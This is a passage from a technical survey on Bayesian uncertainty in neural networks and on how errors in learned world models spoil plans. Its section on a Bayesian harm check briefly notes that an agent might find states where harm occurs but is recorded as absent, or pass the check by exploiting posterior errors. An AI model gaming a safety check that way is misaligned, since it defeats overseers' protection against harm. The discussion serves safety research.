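where ε is the learning rate. With N training examples, the posterior near the minimum is also Gaussian, with covariance A⁻¹/N. For a single weight, SGD has variance εC/(2SA) and the posterior has variance 1/(NA). The two are equal if ε = 2S/(NC), so the right learning rate turns SGD into an exact sampler.

With many weights, one learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Mandt and colleagues show that the learning rate giving the closest match in KL divergence is ε = 2SD/(N · Tr C), where D is the number of weights and Tr C is the sum of their noise variances. Suppose two independent weights have noise variances of 9 and 1. At the best learning rate, SGD's variance is 1.8 times the posterior's for the first weight and 0.2 times for the second. Rescaling the steps by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix would correct this, but the matrix is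 too large to use for most networks.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) likewise finds that SGD behaves like a posterior sampler if its noise is constant and equal in all directions. By contrast, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) exactly solves a model in which SGD ends up on a line in weight space while the posterior spreads over the whole space, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. Their forecasts need not differ much, though, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

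Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, therefore compared functions instead of weights. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times, each time from different random starting weights, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits until it classified every training image correctly as odd or even. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images and counted each distinct set of answers as one function, which gives about 10³⁰ possible functions. For the Bayesian probabilities, they used a Gaussian process, which is equivalent to an infinitely wide Bayesian neural network.

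A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Bayesian method. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Average error on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian method. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because of their architecture's prior, and that SGD has only a secondary effect. The comparison covers 100 ordinary test images, so it doesn't show whether the two methods also agree on unusual inputs, where a planner most needs a warning.

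Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, helps explain why the architecture matters so much. Mandt and colleagues assume that the loss curves upward in every direction, but neural networks typically have directions in which it stays flat. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) notes that many classical large-sample results therefore don't suit neural networks. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by two weights, so that only their product affects the output. If each weight is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the product is within 0.01 of zero with probability 5.6%, and within 0.01 of 0.5 with probability 0.7%. A product of zero gives the simplest function, which ignores the input, so this function takes up about eight times as much weight space as the one with a product of 0.5. If the margin is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the ratio is about 15.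 Lucius Bushnaq, in the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that simple functions have an exponentially larger share of weight space in real networks, so most training methods tend to find them.

### Approximating the posterior over weights

Even if every training run gave an exact sample from the posterior, one sample would not show how much the posterior varies. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights, whose forecasts are averaged. Disagreement among the networks measures epistemic uncertainty. If half of them forecast heads at 0.2 and half at 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.278 bits, as for the unknown coin. If they all forecast 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

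A rollout preserves this information if it picks one network from the ensemble at random and uses it throughout. Ten simulated flips then all land the same way with probability 0.107. If the rollout picks again before every flip, the probability drops to 0.002, because the simulated coin is then equivalent to a fair one.

Dropout needs only one trained network. During training, each step switches off some of the network's units at random. To estimate uncertainty, one keeps switching units off after training, runs the same input many times, and measures the spread of the outputs. The spread depends on the chosen dropout rate as well as on the data. In an extreme case, suppose a model has a single weight and learns to output 1 while dropout switches that weight off half the time. It will then output either 0 or 1 at random, however many examples it is trained on.

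Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions over weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjust the means and variances to minimise the KL divergence from this distribution to the posterior. They then draw sets of weights from it and average the forecasts. Independent Gaussians can't represent links between weights. If the data show that two weights satisfy a × b = 0.5, the posterior lies along a curve, and the approximation covers only a short stretch of it. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, in some simple cases, neither dropout nor independent Gaussians can make a network with one hidden layer much more uncertain in the gap between two well-separated groups of data points.

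Langevin sampling modifies gradient descent by adding noise of a known size. *BayesDLL* (2023), a software library for these methods, gives the update as

w ← w + (η/2) ∇[log P(w) + (N/S) log P(batch | w)] + √η z

where η is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term inside the brackets favours weights that are probable under the prior, and the second favours weights that fit the data. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the samples approach the posterior but move through it more and more slowly. Under the same four assumptions as before, Mandt and colleagues show that a constant step size spreads the weights too widely.

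### Comparison with long, accurate sampling

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) compared these faster methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more accurate method that treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior. Each new sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The full run, on 40,960 small photographs and 512 specialised processors, took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

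The table shows the results for one image network. The corrupted images have added noise, blur and similar damage at several strengths. The last column gives the total variation distance between each method's forecasts and those of the long sampling run on clean images. For the long run itself, the column compares one chain of samples with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from long sampling |
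|---|---|---|---|
| Long sampling | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |

On clean images, averaging over the posterior with a long sampling run worked much better than using one trained network. Ensembles also came closer to the long sampling run than the variational method did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021). On corrupted images, however, the long sampling run did slightly worse than even a single network.

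One likely reason is that the training data leave some weights undetermined. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weight attached to it has no effect on the loss, so its posterior is the same as its prior. When noise brightens that pixel, it changes each sampled network's output by a random amount. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have pushed the unused weight towards zero.

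A model that loses accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can still be useful to a planner if it signals that they are unfamiliar. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often the model was more confident about a familiar image than about one from another dataset. When the other dataset contained photographs of different kinds of object, this share was 0.857 for long sampling from the posterior and 0.853 for the ensemble. When it contained house numbers, the shares were 0.881 and 0.853, while a specialised detector reached 0.991. Long sampling was therefore slightly better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but far from the best available method.

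Bushnaq disputes that the long run sampled the true posterior. Different chains gave similar forecasts, and 91% of the class probabilities passed a standard convergence check, but some individual weights clearly failed it. Bushnaq suspects that the chains jumped between regions of weight space without spending enough time in the large regions that hold simple functions. He also argues that true Bayesian updating could not generalise worse than SGD.

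His second argument is weaker than the first. Long sampling did beat SGD on clean images. Bayesian updating isn't guaranteed to do better on corrupted images, because they come from a different source than the training data. Some differences in weights are also harmless, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the weights but not the function it computes. Kobialka et al. (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, argue more generally that a sampler that stays in one region is not inherently worse. But Izmailov and colleagues accept that they can't prove convergence, because every chain could have missed the same important region.

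### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that Bayesian neural networks forecast better if one makes the posterior sharper than Bayes' rule allows. They raise it to a power set by a temperature T:

P_T(w | D) ∝ [P(D | w) P(w)]^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and T below 1 gives a "cold" one. In the two-coin example, the posterior odds after heads, heads, tails are 4 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 16 to 1, which raises its probability from 0.8 to 0.941. SafeBayes, the repair for misspecified regression, has the opposite effect because it gives the evidence less weight.

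If the prior and likelihood were right, cooling could only make the expected log loss worse, so researchers have looked for errors in both. Izmailov and colleagues blame data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirror images. When they turned it off in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the effect disappeared. On film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains that a simple treatment of augmentation undercounts the data, which makes the likelihood too weak. But it also cites a study that corrected this and still found an effect.

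Another explanation is the way researchers build benchmark datasets. If a dataset keeps only images that three people independently gave the same label, each recorded label represents three pieces of evidence. The likelihood should then be cubed, and a cold posterior partly compensates for counting the label only once. Other researchers blame the usual Gaussian priors, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that priors which allow more extreme weights reduce the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects these explanations by showing that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, fitting the training data too loosely. The effect probably has several causes, and the *Primer* describes it as not fully explained.

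*Priors Matter* (2025) reports the same effect in agents trained with Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a network learns the expected return of each action. Agents with lower temperatures scored higher on a set of simplified Atari games. Lowering the temperature understates epistemic uncertainty by design, so better scores do not mean that the model estimates its uncertainty more accurately.

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks. These did better than ordinary ensembles on unfamiliar data, but once the ensembles were large enough, ordinary ones consistently did better on data like the training data.

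### Updating in stages

An agent's data arrive over time, so it must be able to update an existing posterior. Exact inference gives the same result whether the data arrive together or in stages:

P(w | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₂ | w) P(w | D₁)

When a Bayesian model learns from two datasets in turn, the posterior after the first becomes the prior for the second. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested whether common approximations behave this way, using synthetic regression and real image classification. They examined variational inference, Langevin sampling, the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted to the curvature at the trained weights) and SWAG (a Gaussian fitted to the weights that SGD visits late in training). These methods updated inconsistently, lost information from earlier data when they received data in stages,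 and gave forecasts that were not consistent with one another in the way Bayesian inference requires.

A small calculation shows how forgetting can happen. Let a and b be two weights with independent Gaussian priors, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A first measurement gives a + b = 2 and a second gives a = 2, each with noise variance 0.1. In the exact posterior, the weights are negatively correlated after the first measurement, so when the second raises the estimate of a, it lowers the estimate of b. A variational method that fits independent Gaussians after each measurement drops this correlation, so the second measurement leaves its estimate of b unchanged.

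| Method | Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Estimate of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.83 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
| Variational, both measurements together | 1.83 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
| Variational, one measurement at a time | 1.45 | 0.95 | 2.40 |

The variational method gets the right averages if it processes both measurements together. If it processes them in stages, its final estimate is 2.40 for a sum already measured as 2. A test that trains the model only once, on all the data, would not detect this problem.

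Papamarkou and colleagues cite these failures to argue for keeping an agent's beliefs in separate software. They consider a full posterior over a language model's weights infeasible in realistic systems, and they point to Kirsch's argument that such posteriors may represent epistemic uncertainty poorly when a network has far more weights than it needs. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) gives up the usual progression from prior to posterior. Its method updates the weights after each observation by a direct formula, without storing old data, and uses the result to build a distribution over forecasts. This suits decisions that leave no time for long sampling, such as a recommender system's choice of what to show next.

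### Uncertainty from a model's own continuations

We can measure an in-context learner's epistemic uncertainty without a distribution over its weights. As in the martingale test, we sample a prediction from the model, add it to the context as data, and repeat. If the model is predicting coin flips, the share of heads in a long continuation is one plausible value of the coin's bias. Generating more continuations from the same starting point gives more values, and their spread measures the model's uncertainty about the bias.

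For an exact forecaster with the two-coin prior, the method recovers the posterior. After heads, heads, tails, 80% of the forecaster's continuations settle near 80% heads and 20% settle near 20% heads. If the prior instead put all its weight on a fair coin, every continuation would settle near 50% heads.

The method depends on the martingale property, which Falck and colleagues found that language models often violate. If forecasts drift as a model reads its own output, the spread of the continuations partly reflects that drift. Prior-data fitted networks may do better. The position paper *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports that the average spread of these networks' forecasts shrinks slightly over the first few simulated observations and then stays stable.

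Long continuations also take a lot of computation. The computation for one forecast grows with the square of the number of observations, so the total for a continuation grows with the cube of its length. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) avoids both problems by using the network only for the first forecast, then generating the continuation with a simple updating rule that is guaranteed to have the martingale property. This makes the result coherent, but the rule, not the network, determines how much each new observation changes the forecast.

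Continuations can reveal uncertainty only among the possibilities the model allows. For example, when the forecaster that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 is given flips of a fair coin, it usually ends up assigning nearly all its probability to one of the two. Nearly all its continuations would then settle near that bias, and their narrow spread would make the model look well informed. The networks in an ensemble trained on the same two coins would probably all make the same mistake.

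Language models pose a further difficulty because, as Papamarkou and colleagues point out, their uncertainty about the next word can be high while their uncertainty about the facts is low, or the reverse. A model may be sure that a key is in the kitchen but undecided between "The key is in the kitchen" and "It's in the kitchen". Or it may be sure that its answer will begin with "The key is in the" but highly uncertain about the room. An agent looking for the key needs the probability of each room, added up over all the ways of naming it.

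## How do errors in the model become errors in the plan?

Errors in a world model lead to bad plans in two ways. Small errors in single predictions add up over the steps of a plan, so the model can misjudge the plan's total reward even when each prediction is nearly right. A planner also picks the plan that looks best among many, which is often one the model overrates. The standard guarantees for plans require very small errors wherever the plan leads, which may be far from the training data.

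### The simulation lemma

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the expected discounted return from that state. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced, bounds the difference between a policy's value computed from a model and its true value.

Take one fixed policy, and suppose that the agent sees the state and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and Rmax. Let P(s′ | s) be the true probability of the next state under this policy and P̂(s′ | s) the model's probability, with a total variation distance of at most ε between them in every state. The true value V and the model's value V̂ both equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

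V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the error from the current prediction. The model puts at most ε of the probability on the wrong states, and two states can differ in value by at most Rmax/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γεRmax/(1 − γ). The second sum is the error carried back from later steps. It is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest value error in any state. Therefore Δ ≤ γεRmax/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

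Δ ≤ γεRmax / (1 − γ)²

A longer horizon increases the plan's error in two ways, because the model has more chances to be wrong and each mistake can affect more future reward.

This proof overcounts. It charges the model for a new error at every step, even in rollouts that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the true and predicted distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε)^t remains. This leads to the exact worst case for known rewards:

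Δ ≤ Rmax [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

The table compares the two bounds for Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.99 the lemma is almost useless, and at 0.999 its bound is ten times the largest possible error. The exact bound can always be reached. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking for good at each step. With γ = 0.99, the machine's true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 50.3, although each of the model's predictions is off by only one percentage point.

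When a planner compares policies, it may underrate the best one by up to Δ and overrate the one it chooses by up to Δ. If the model's error is at most ε for every action in every state, then by Lobel and Parr's argument the chosen policy can be worse than the best one by up to 2Δ.

### From bits to planning error

Tests of trained networks usually report errors in bits, while the lemma needs a total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality connects them. If the KL divergence between two forecasts is g bits, their total variation distance is at most

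√(g × ln 2 / 2)

A gap of 0.01 bits therefore guarantees only that ε is at most 0.059. This is close to the best possible guarantee, because someone who gives heads a probability of 0.559 on a fair coin loses just 0.01 bits per flip. The next table applies the exact bound to these values of ε, assuming the gap is no larger for any state and action.

| Gap (bits) | Guaranteed ε | Worst value error, γ = 0.9 (out of 10) | Worst value error, γ = 0.99 (out of 100) |
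|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 3.5 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 65 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0059 | 0.50 | 37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0019 | 0.17 | 16 |

Because of the square root, reducing ε tenfold requires a gap 100 times smaller. Agarwal and colleagues' transformer came within about 0.001 bits of the exact forecast for bijections. This is excellent accuracy for forecasting, but an error of this size could in the worst case account for two thirds of the possible value for a planner with γ = 0.99.

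The same gap can also hide a large relative error in a small risk. If an accident has a probability of 0.66% and the model gives it 0.1%, the model loses only about 0.01 bits, but it underestimates the accident's probability by a factor of more than six.

The assumption behind the table is hard to meet, because a measured gap to Bayes is an average that rare histories barely affect and untried actions don't affect at all. For example, the average gap is 0.01 bits if a forecaster has no error on 99 histories in 100 but is off by a full bit on the other, where it gives probability 0.5 to something that is certain to happen. If a plan leads to those rare histories, the relevant ε is 0.5.

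A small average error can be enough if the average covers the right situations. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case ε with the expected error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model's rollouts. Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages, so a small average gap along those rollouts would guarantee a small value error. But the planner chooses a policy only after the model has been trained, so the average gap may be small on the training data and still be large along those rollouts.

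### Planning from a summary of the past

The lemma assumes that the agent sees the state. Usually it doesn't, and it has to plan from some summary of its history, such as a belief state or the memory of a recurrent network. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this summary must preserve. They call it an approximate information state if two errors are small after every history and for every action:

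- The expected reward predicted from the summary is within ε_r of the expected reward given the full history.
- The distribution of the next summary, predicted from the current one, is within δ of its true distribution given the full history.

If B is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the planner computes with this model, and δ is a total variation distance, the value error is at most

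α = (ε_r + γδB) / (1 − γ)

The resulting policy is worse than the best one by at most 2α. When rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, B is at most Rmax/(1 − γ), and with exact rewards the bound on α again reduces to the simulation lemma. An exact belief state has ε_r = δ = 0.

Subramanian and colleagues show that an agent meets the condition on the next summary if it computes each new summary from the old one, the action and the new observation, and predicts that observation to within δ. A recurrent network's summary is its memory, which it updates in this way by design, so its error in predicting observations, converted from bits as above, can serve as δ. This links training on prediction directly to planning, but only if the error is small after every history. *AURA* (2026) applies the same two conditions to the memory of robot policies.

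These guarantees can be very pessimistic. Suppose an agent in the two-coin game stores its belief in the 0.8 coin as 0.81 when the correct value is 0.80. With γ = 0.9, errors of this size raise Subramanian and colleagues' bound for approximate beliefs above 10, the largest possible return. Yet the agent loses nothing, because it should keep the coin whenever its belief is above 0.5. The error would matter only if it moved the belief across 0.5.

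A summary can also predict observations poorly without making the plan any worse. If a robot works in a room with a television, and the picture affects neither the robot's rewards nor anything that leads to them, leaving the picture out of the summary won't change the planner's values. But a model built on this summary will have a high log loss on the robot's video. Subramanian and colleagues make this precise with a tighter bound, in which the only prediction error is the error in the expected value of the next summary. Log loss therefore gives too little weight to rare events that greatly reduce reward, and too much to details that don't affect it.

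### When errors grow from step to step

Total variation distance treats every wrong state as completely wrong. In many physical tasks, what matters is how far the predicted state is from the true one. If a model makes a new error of size e at each step, and the dynamics multiply existing errors by up to L, then the error after k steps, starting from a correct state, is at most

e (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

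With e = 0.01 and L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. With L = 1.1, the bound on the error reaches 11.6 after 50 steps. A room with a thermostat resembles the first case, since the temperature returns to its set point despite the model's small earlier errors. Colliding billiard balls resemble the second, since collisions amplify small errors.

Errors in different parts of a model can also feed each other. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study models that represent the world as a network of nodes, such as tools or agents, joined by edges that the model has to predict too. Suppose that at each step, node errors shrink to 0.9 of their size and so do edge errors, but each kind also adds 0.2 of its size to the other. Their formula for the combined growth factor then gives

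½ [0.9 + 0.9 + √(0 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.2)] = 1.1

Each kind of error would die out if it were the only one, but together they grow by 10% per step. Song and Cai also prove that if γ times the growth factor is above 1, their bound on the loss from planning grows faster than linearly with the length of the plan. In this example, the product is just below 1 when γ is 0.9 and above 1 when γ is 0.95. Such bounds limit how large the errors can get but don't predict their actual size. Of the seven kinds of graph in their tests, the one with by far the largest estimated growth factor had the smallest median error after 32 steps.

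Both analyses also assume that the model's single-step accuracy stays the same throughout the rollout. In practice, once a rollout has drifted, the model receives inputs unlike its training data, so each new prediction may be worse than the last.

### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the planner overestimates the value of its chosen plan by about 2.5 on average. With 10 plans the average is about 1.5, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Each estimate is unbiased before the planner chooses, but the chosen plan's estimate tends to be too high because picking the highest estimate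 favors plans with positive errors.

When all the plans are equally good, the agent gets less reward than the model predicted, but no other plan would have earned more. The agent loses reward when the model estimates the value of some plans more accurately than others. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 1 and the model values it correctly, while every unfamiliar plan is worth 0 but the model's estimate of its value has a random error with standard deviation 1.

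| Unfamiliar plans considered | Apparent value of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.00 |

Searching over more plans can raise the return that the model predicts while lowering the return that the agent actually gets, a problem called model exploitation. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so it favours plans that the model overrates. Errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, so the search also draws the agent towards situations that the model has little data on. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as a large discrepancy between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality.

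An exact Bayesian planner with the right prior would not have this problem, because it would estimate each plan's value by the posterior mean, which pulls noisy estimates towards values that are likely under the prior. If its prior put the value of unfamiliar plans at 0, it would ignore the noise and choose the familiar plan. More generally, the posterior mean of the chosen plan is correct on average however many plans the planner compares, because the choice adds no information to the posterior. A planner can exploit a learned model because the model only approximates this posterior, or because its prior is wrong.

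### Shorter rollouts

One remedy is to simulate only a few steps at a time. Janner and colleagues start each rollout from a real state the agent has visited, run the model for k steps, and use many short rollouts to improve the policy. They call these branched rollouts.

Their analysis uses two errors. The model error ε_m is the average total variation distance under the policy that collected the data, and the policy shift ε_π is the largest distance between that policy's choice of actions and the new policy's. The return of the new policy is at least its return in the branched rollouts minus

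2Rmax [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

The terms with γ^k shrink as rollouts get longer, because the new policy controls more of the simulated future. The last term grows because the model can make errors over more steps. Inside the brackets, extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps reduces the γ^k terms by a total of γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) and increases the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The increase is always larger than the reduction, so according to this bound the best rollout length is zero and the agent should never use its model.

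Janner and colleagues' general bound can't justify using a model, which they attribute to its assumption that the model's error grows by 2ε_π when the policy changes. They measured this growth and found that it slowed as the model got more data. If ε_m′ is the model's actual error under the new policy, an extra step adds an error of only ε_m′/(1 − γ), and it is worthwhile as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, this condition allows 69 steps if ε_m′ is 0.05 and none if it is above 0.1. This argument for using a model therefore depends on measuring how well the model generalises.

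Short rollouts also have drawbacks. They don't reach distant rewards, so the agent must separately estimate the value of the states where they stop, and this estimate can be wrong too. They also start only from states the agent has visited. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) varies the length of rollouts to keep them inside a chosen region of states, and its guarantee then depends on the model's worst error in that region.

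Janner and colleagues combine short rollouts with an ensemble of networks and report that this is enough to prevent the policy from exploiting the model's errors. They pick a network from the ensemble at random for each prediction instead of keeping one for the whole rollout, which treats uncertainty about the dynamics as new randomness at each step. This distorts short rollouts less than long ones.

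### Penalties for uncertainty

Another remedy is to lower the value of plans that the model knows little about. The algebra behind the simulation lemma shows how large the penalty has to be. If ε(s, a) is the model's error for action a in state s, a policy's value in the model can exceed its true value by at most

[γRmax/(1 − γ)] × (expected discounted sum of ε(s, a) along the model's rollouts)

A planner that subtracts λε(s, a) from every reward, with λ = γRmax/(1 − γ), therefore never overestimates a policy's value. With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, λ is 99. An error of 0.01 then subtracts 0.99 from a reward that is at most 1, which would make most learned models unusable. A smaller penalty is more practical but loses the guarantee.

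The true error is also unknown, so practical methods must estimate it. Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed MOPO in 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It uses an ensemble of networks that each predict a range of outcomes, and bases its penalty on the widest range. A range can be wide because the outcome is random as well as because the model is inaccurate, so MOPO may penalise a coin toss even when the networks predict the odds correctly. MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues proposed in the same year, measures how much the networks' predictions differ. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode ends with a very low reward. Both methods work only as well as their ensembles detect situations unlike those in the training data.

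A fixed penalty also protects less when the planner considers more plans. In the example with one familiar plan, suppose the planner subtracts 2, or two standard deviations, from its estimate of each unfamiliar plan. With 100 unfamiliar plans, it still chooses the familiar one 87% of the time. With 10,000, it almost never does, because at least one estimate is almost certain to be more than three standard deviations too high. The penalty can also make the planner reject a better plan. If the only unfamiliar plan were actually worth 2, twice as much as the familiar one, the planner would reject it 84% of the time. After rejecting it, the agent would never collect the data that could correct its estimate.

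### Models trained for what affects value

Because the bound is exact, a better analysis cannot tighten it, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from changing what the model learns to do. Training on log loss devotes a network's capacity to whatever reduces the loss most. If learning the television schedule reduces the loss by 1 bit per step and learning to recognise a wet floor reduces it by 0.01 bits, a small network will learn the schedule first, even if the robot falls over on wet floors.

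Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2020, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They call a model value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions v, if

r̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) v(s′) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) v(s′)

for every state, every policy in the first set and every function in the second. The model's probabilities can be wrong as long as the errors cancel in these sums. For example, if two next states have the same value under every v in the set, the model can confuse them without any effect on the plan. This is close to Subramanian and colleagues' tighter bound, which also counts only errors in expected value.

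Larger sets of policies and functions leave fewer models that qualify, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only the true environment remains. Smaller sets make the model easier to learn but limit its use. If the robot's owner later asks it to switch the television off when the news ends, the robot can't plan this with a model that ignores the schedule. Value equivalence alone also doesn't prevent the planner from exploiting the model's errors, because the planner can search policies outside the set, where the model's accuracy isn't guaranteed. Nor does such a model provide Bayesian forecasts. Its probabilities only have to produce the right expected values, so an agent can't rely on them to judge the risk of a rare accident.

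### Guarding against the worst plausible hypothesis

A penalty for uncertainty lowers the estimated value of a plan. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a check that blocks any action whose probability of harm might be too high. The paper considers a set of hypotheses about the world, one of which is correct. The posterior predictive is a weighted average of their predictions, so it can be wrong if the other hypotheses outweigh the correct one. If all the hypotheses fit the data equally well, it is safer to use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.

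Since some theories fit the data better than others, Bengio and colleagues choose a "cautious but plausible" one. For a proposed action x, it is the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

They prove that, with enough data, the true probability of harm is at most the probability under this theory, but they don't show how much data is enough. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the theories are distinct and can be put in a list, which may be infinite, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero.

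An agent's observations usually depend on earlier ones. For this case, Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of harm by the highest probability of harm under any theory whose posterior exceeds a threshold α. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, because the true theory's posterior has a probability of at most δ of ever falling to α.

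Suppose tails would cause harm in the two-coin game and δ = 0.05. Each coin has a prior probability of 0.5, so α must be below 0.025. We can use α = 0.02.

| Flips so far | Average probability of harm | Cautious theory | Highest among theories above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| heads, heads | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| heads, heads, heads | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After two heads, the cautious theory is already the 0.8 coin. If the agent holds the 0.2 coin and has been lucky, the true probability of harm is four times what this theory gives. The threshold check still counts the 0.2 coin, whose posterior is 0.059, and drops it only when heads outnumber tails by three. If the agent holds the 0.2 coin and keeps flipping it, the probability that heads ever lead by three is 1/64.

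The advantage of the threshold version over a fixed penalty is that its bound holds for every action at once, as long as the true theory stays on the list. A planner can therefore search millions of actions for one that passes the check without weakening the guarantee.

The check can make the agent too cautious. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.01, the check has to consider every theory with a posterior above one in a hundred million. One of those theories may predict harm from almost any action, and the agent would then do nothing. A higher threshold would let the agent act but might exclude the true theory.

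The guarantee also fails when the true theory isn't on the list, because the theory the posterior settles on can underestimate the risk. For example, if the list contains only the biases 0.2 and 0.8, the check could estimate the probability of tails as 0.2 for a fair coin.

The check is also difficult to apply to a trained network, because a network trained on prediction outputs the average over hypotheses, while the check requires each hypothesis's forecast and posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues assume enough computation to approximate these, and leave open how errors in the approximation affect safety. They also point out that an agent might find states in which harm occurs but is recorded as absent. A planner that searches widely can find actions that pass the check because of errors in an approximate posterior, so the guarantee against exploitation holds only as far as the posterior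 is accurate.

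## How well do agents plan with learned world models in practice?

Agents that plan with learned world models play board games and video games very well, and some can move objects with a robot arm. They are much less reliable when the goal is further ahead than they simulate. A more accurate model doesn't always fix this, because success also depends on how far ahead the planner looks and how it scores the simulated outcomes.

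Most of these agents plan in one of three ways. In all three, a network turns each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the list of pixels in an image. The systems differ in what the model learns to predict and in how the agent uses the predictions.

### Dreamer: practice in imagined rollouts

Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents carry an approximate belief state from step to step. It consists of a memory h, which summarises the past, and a random variable z, which covers what the memory leaves uncertain. At each step, the agent does the following:

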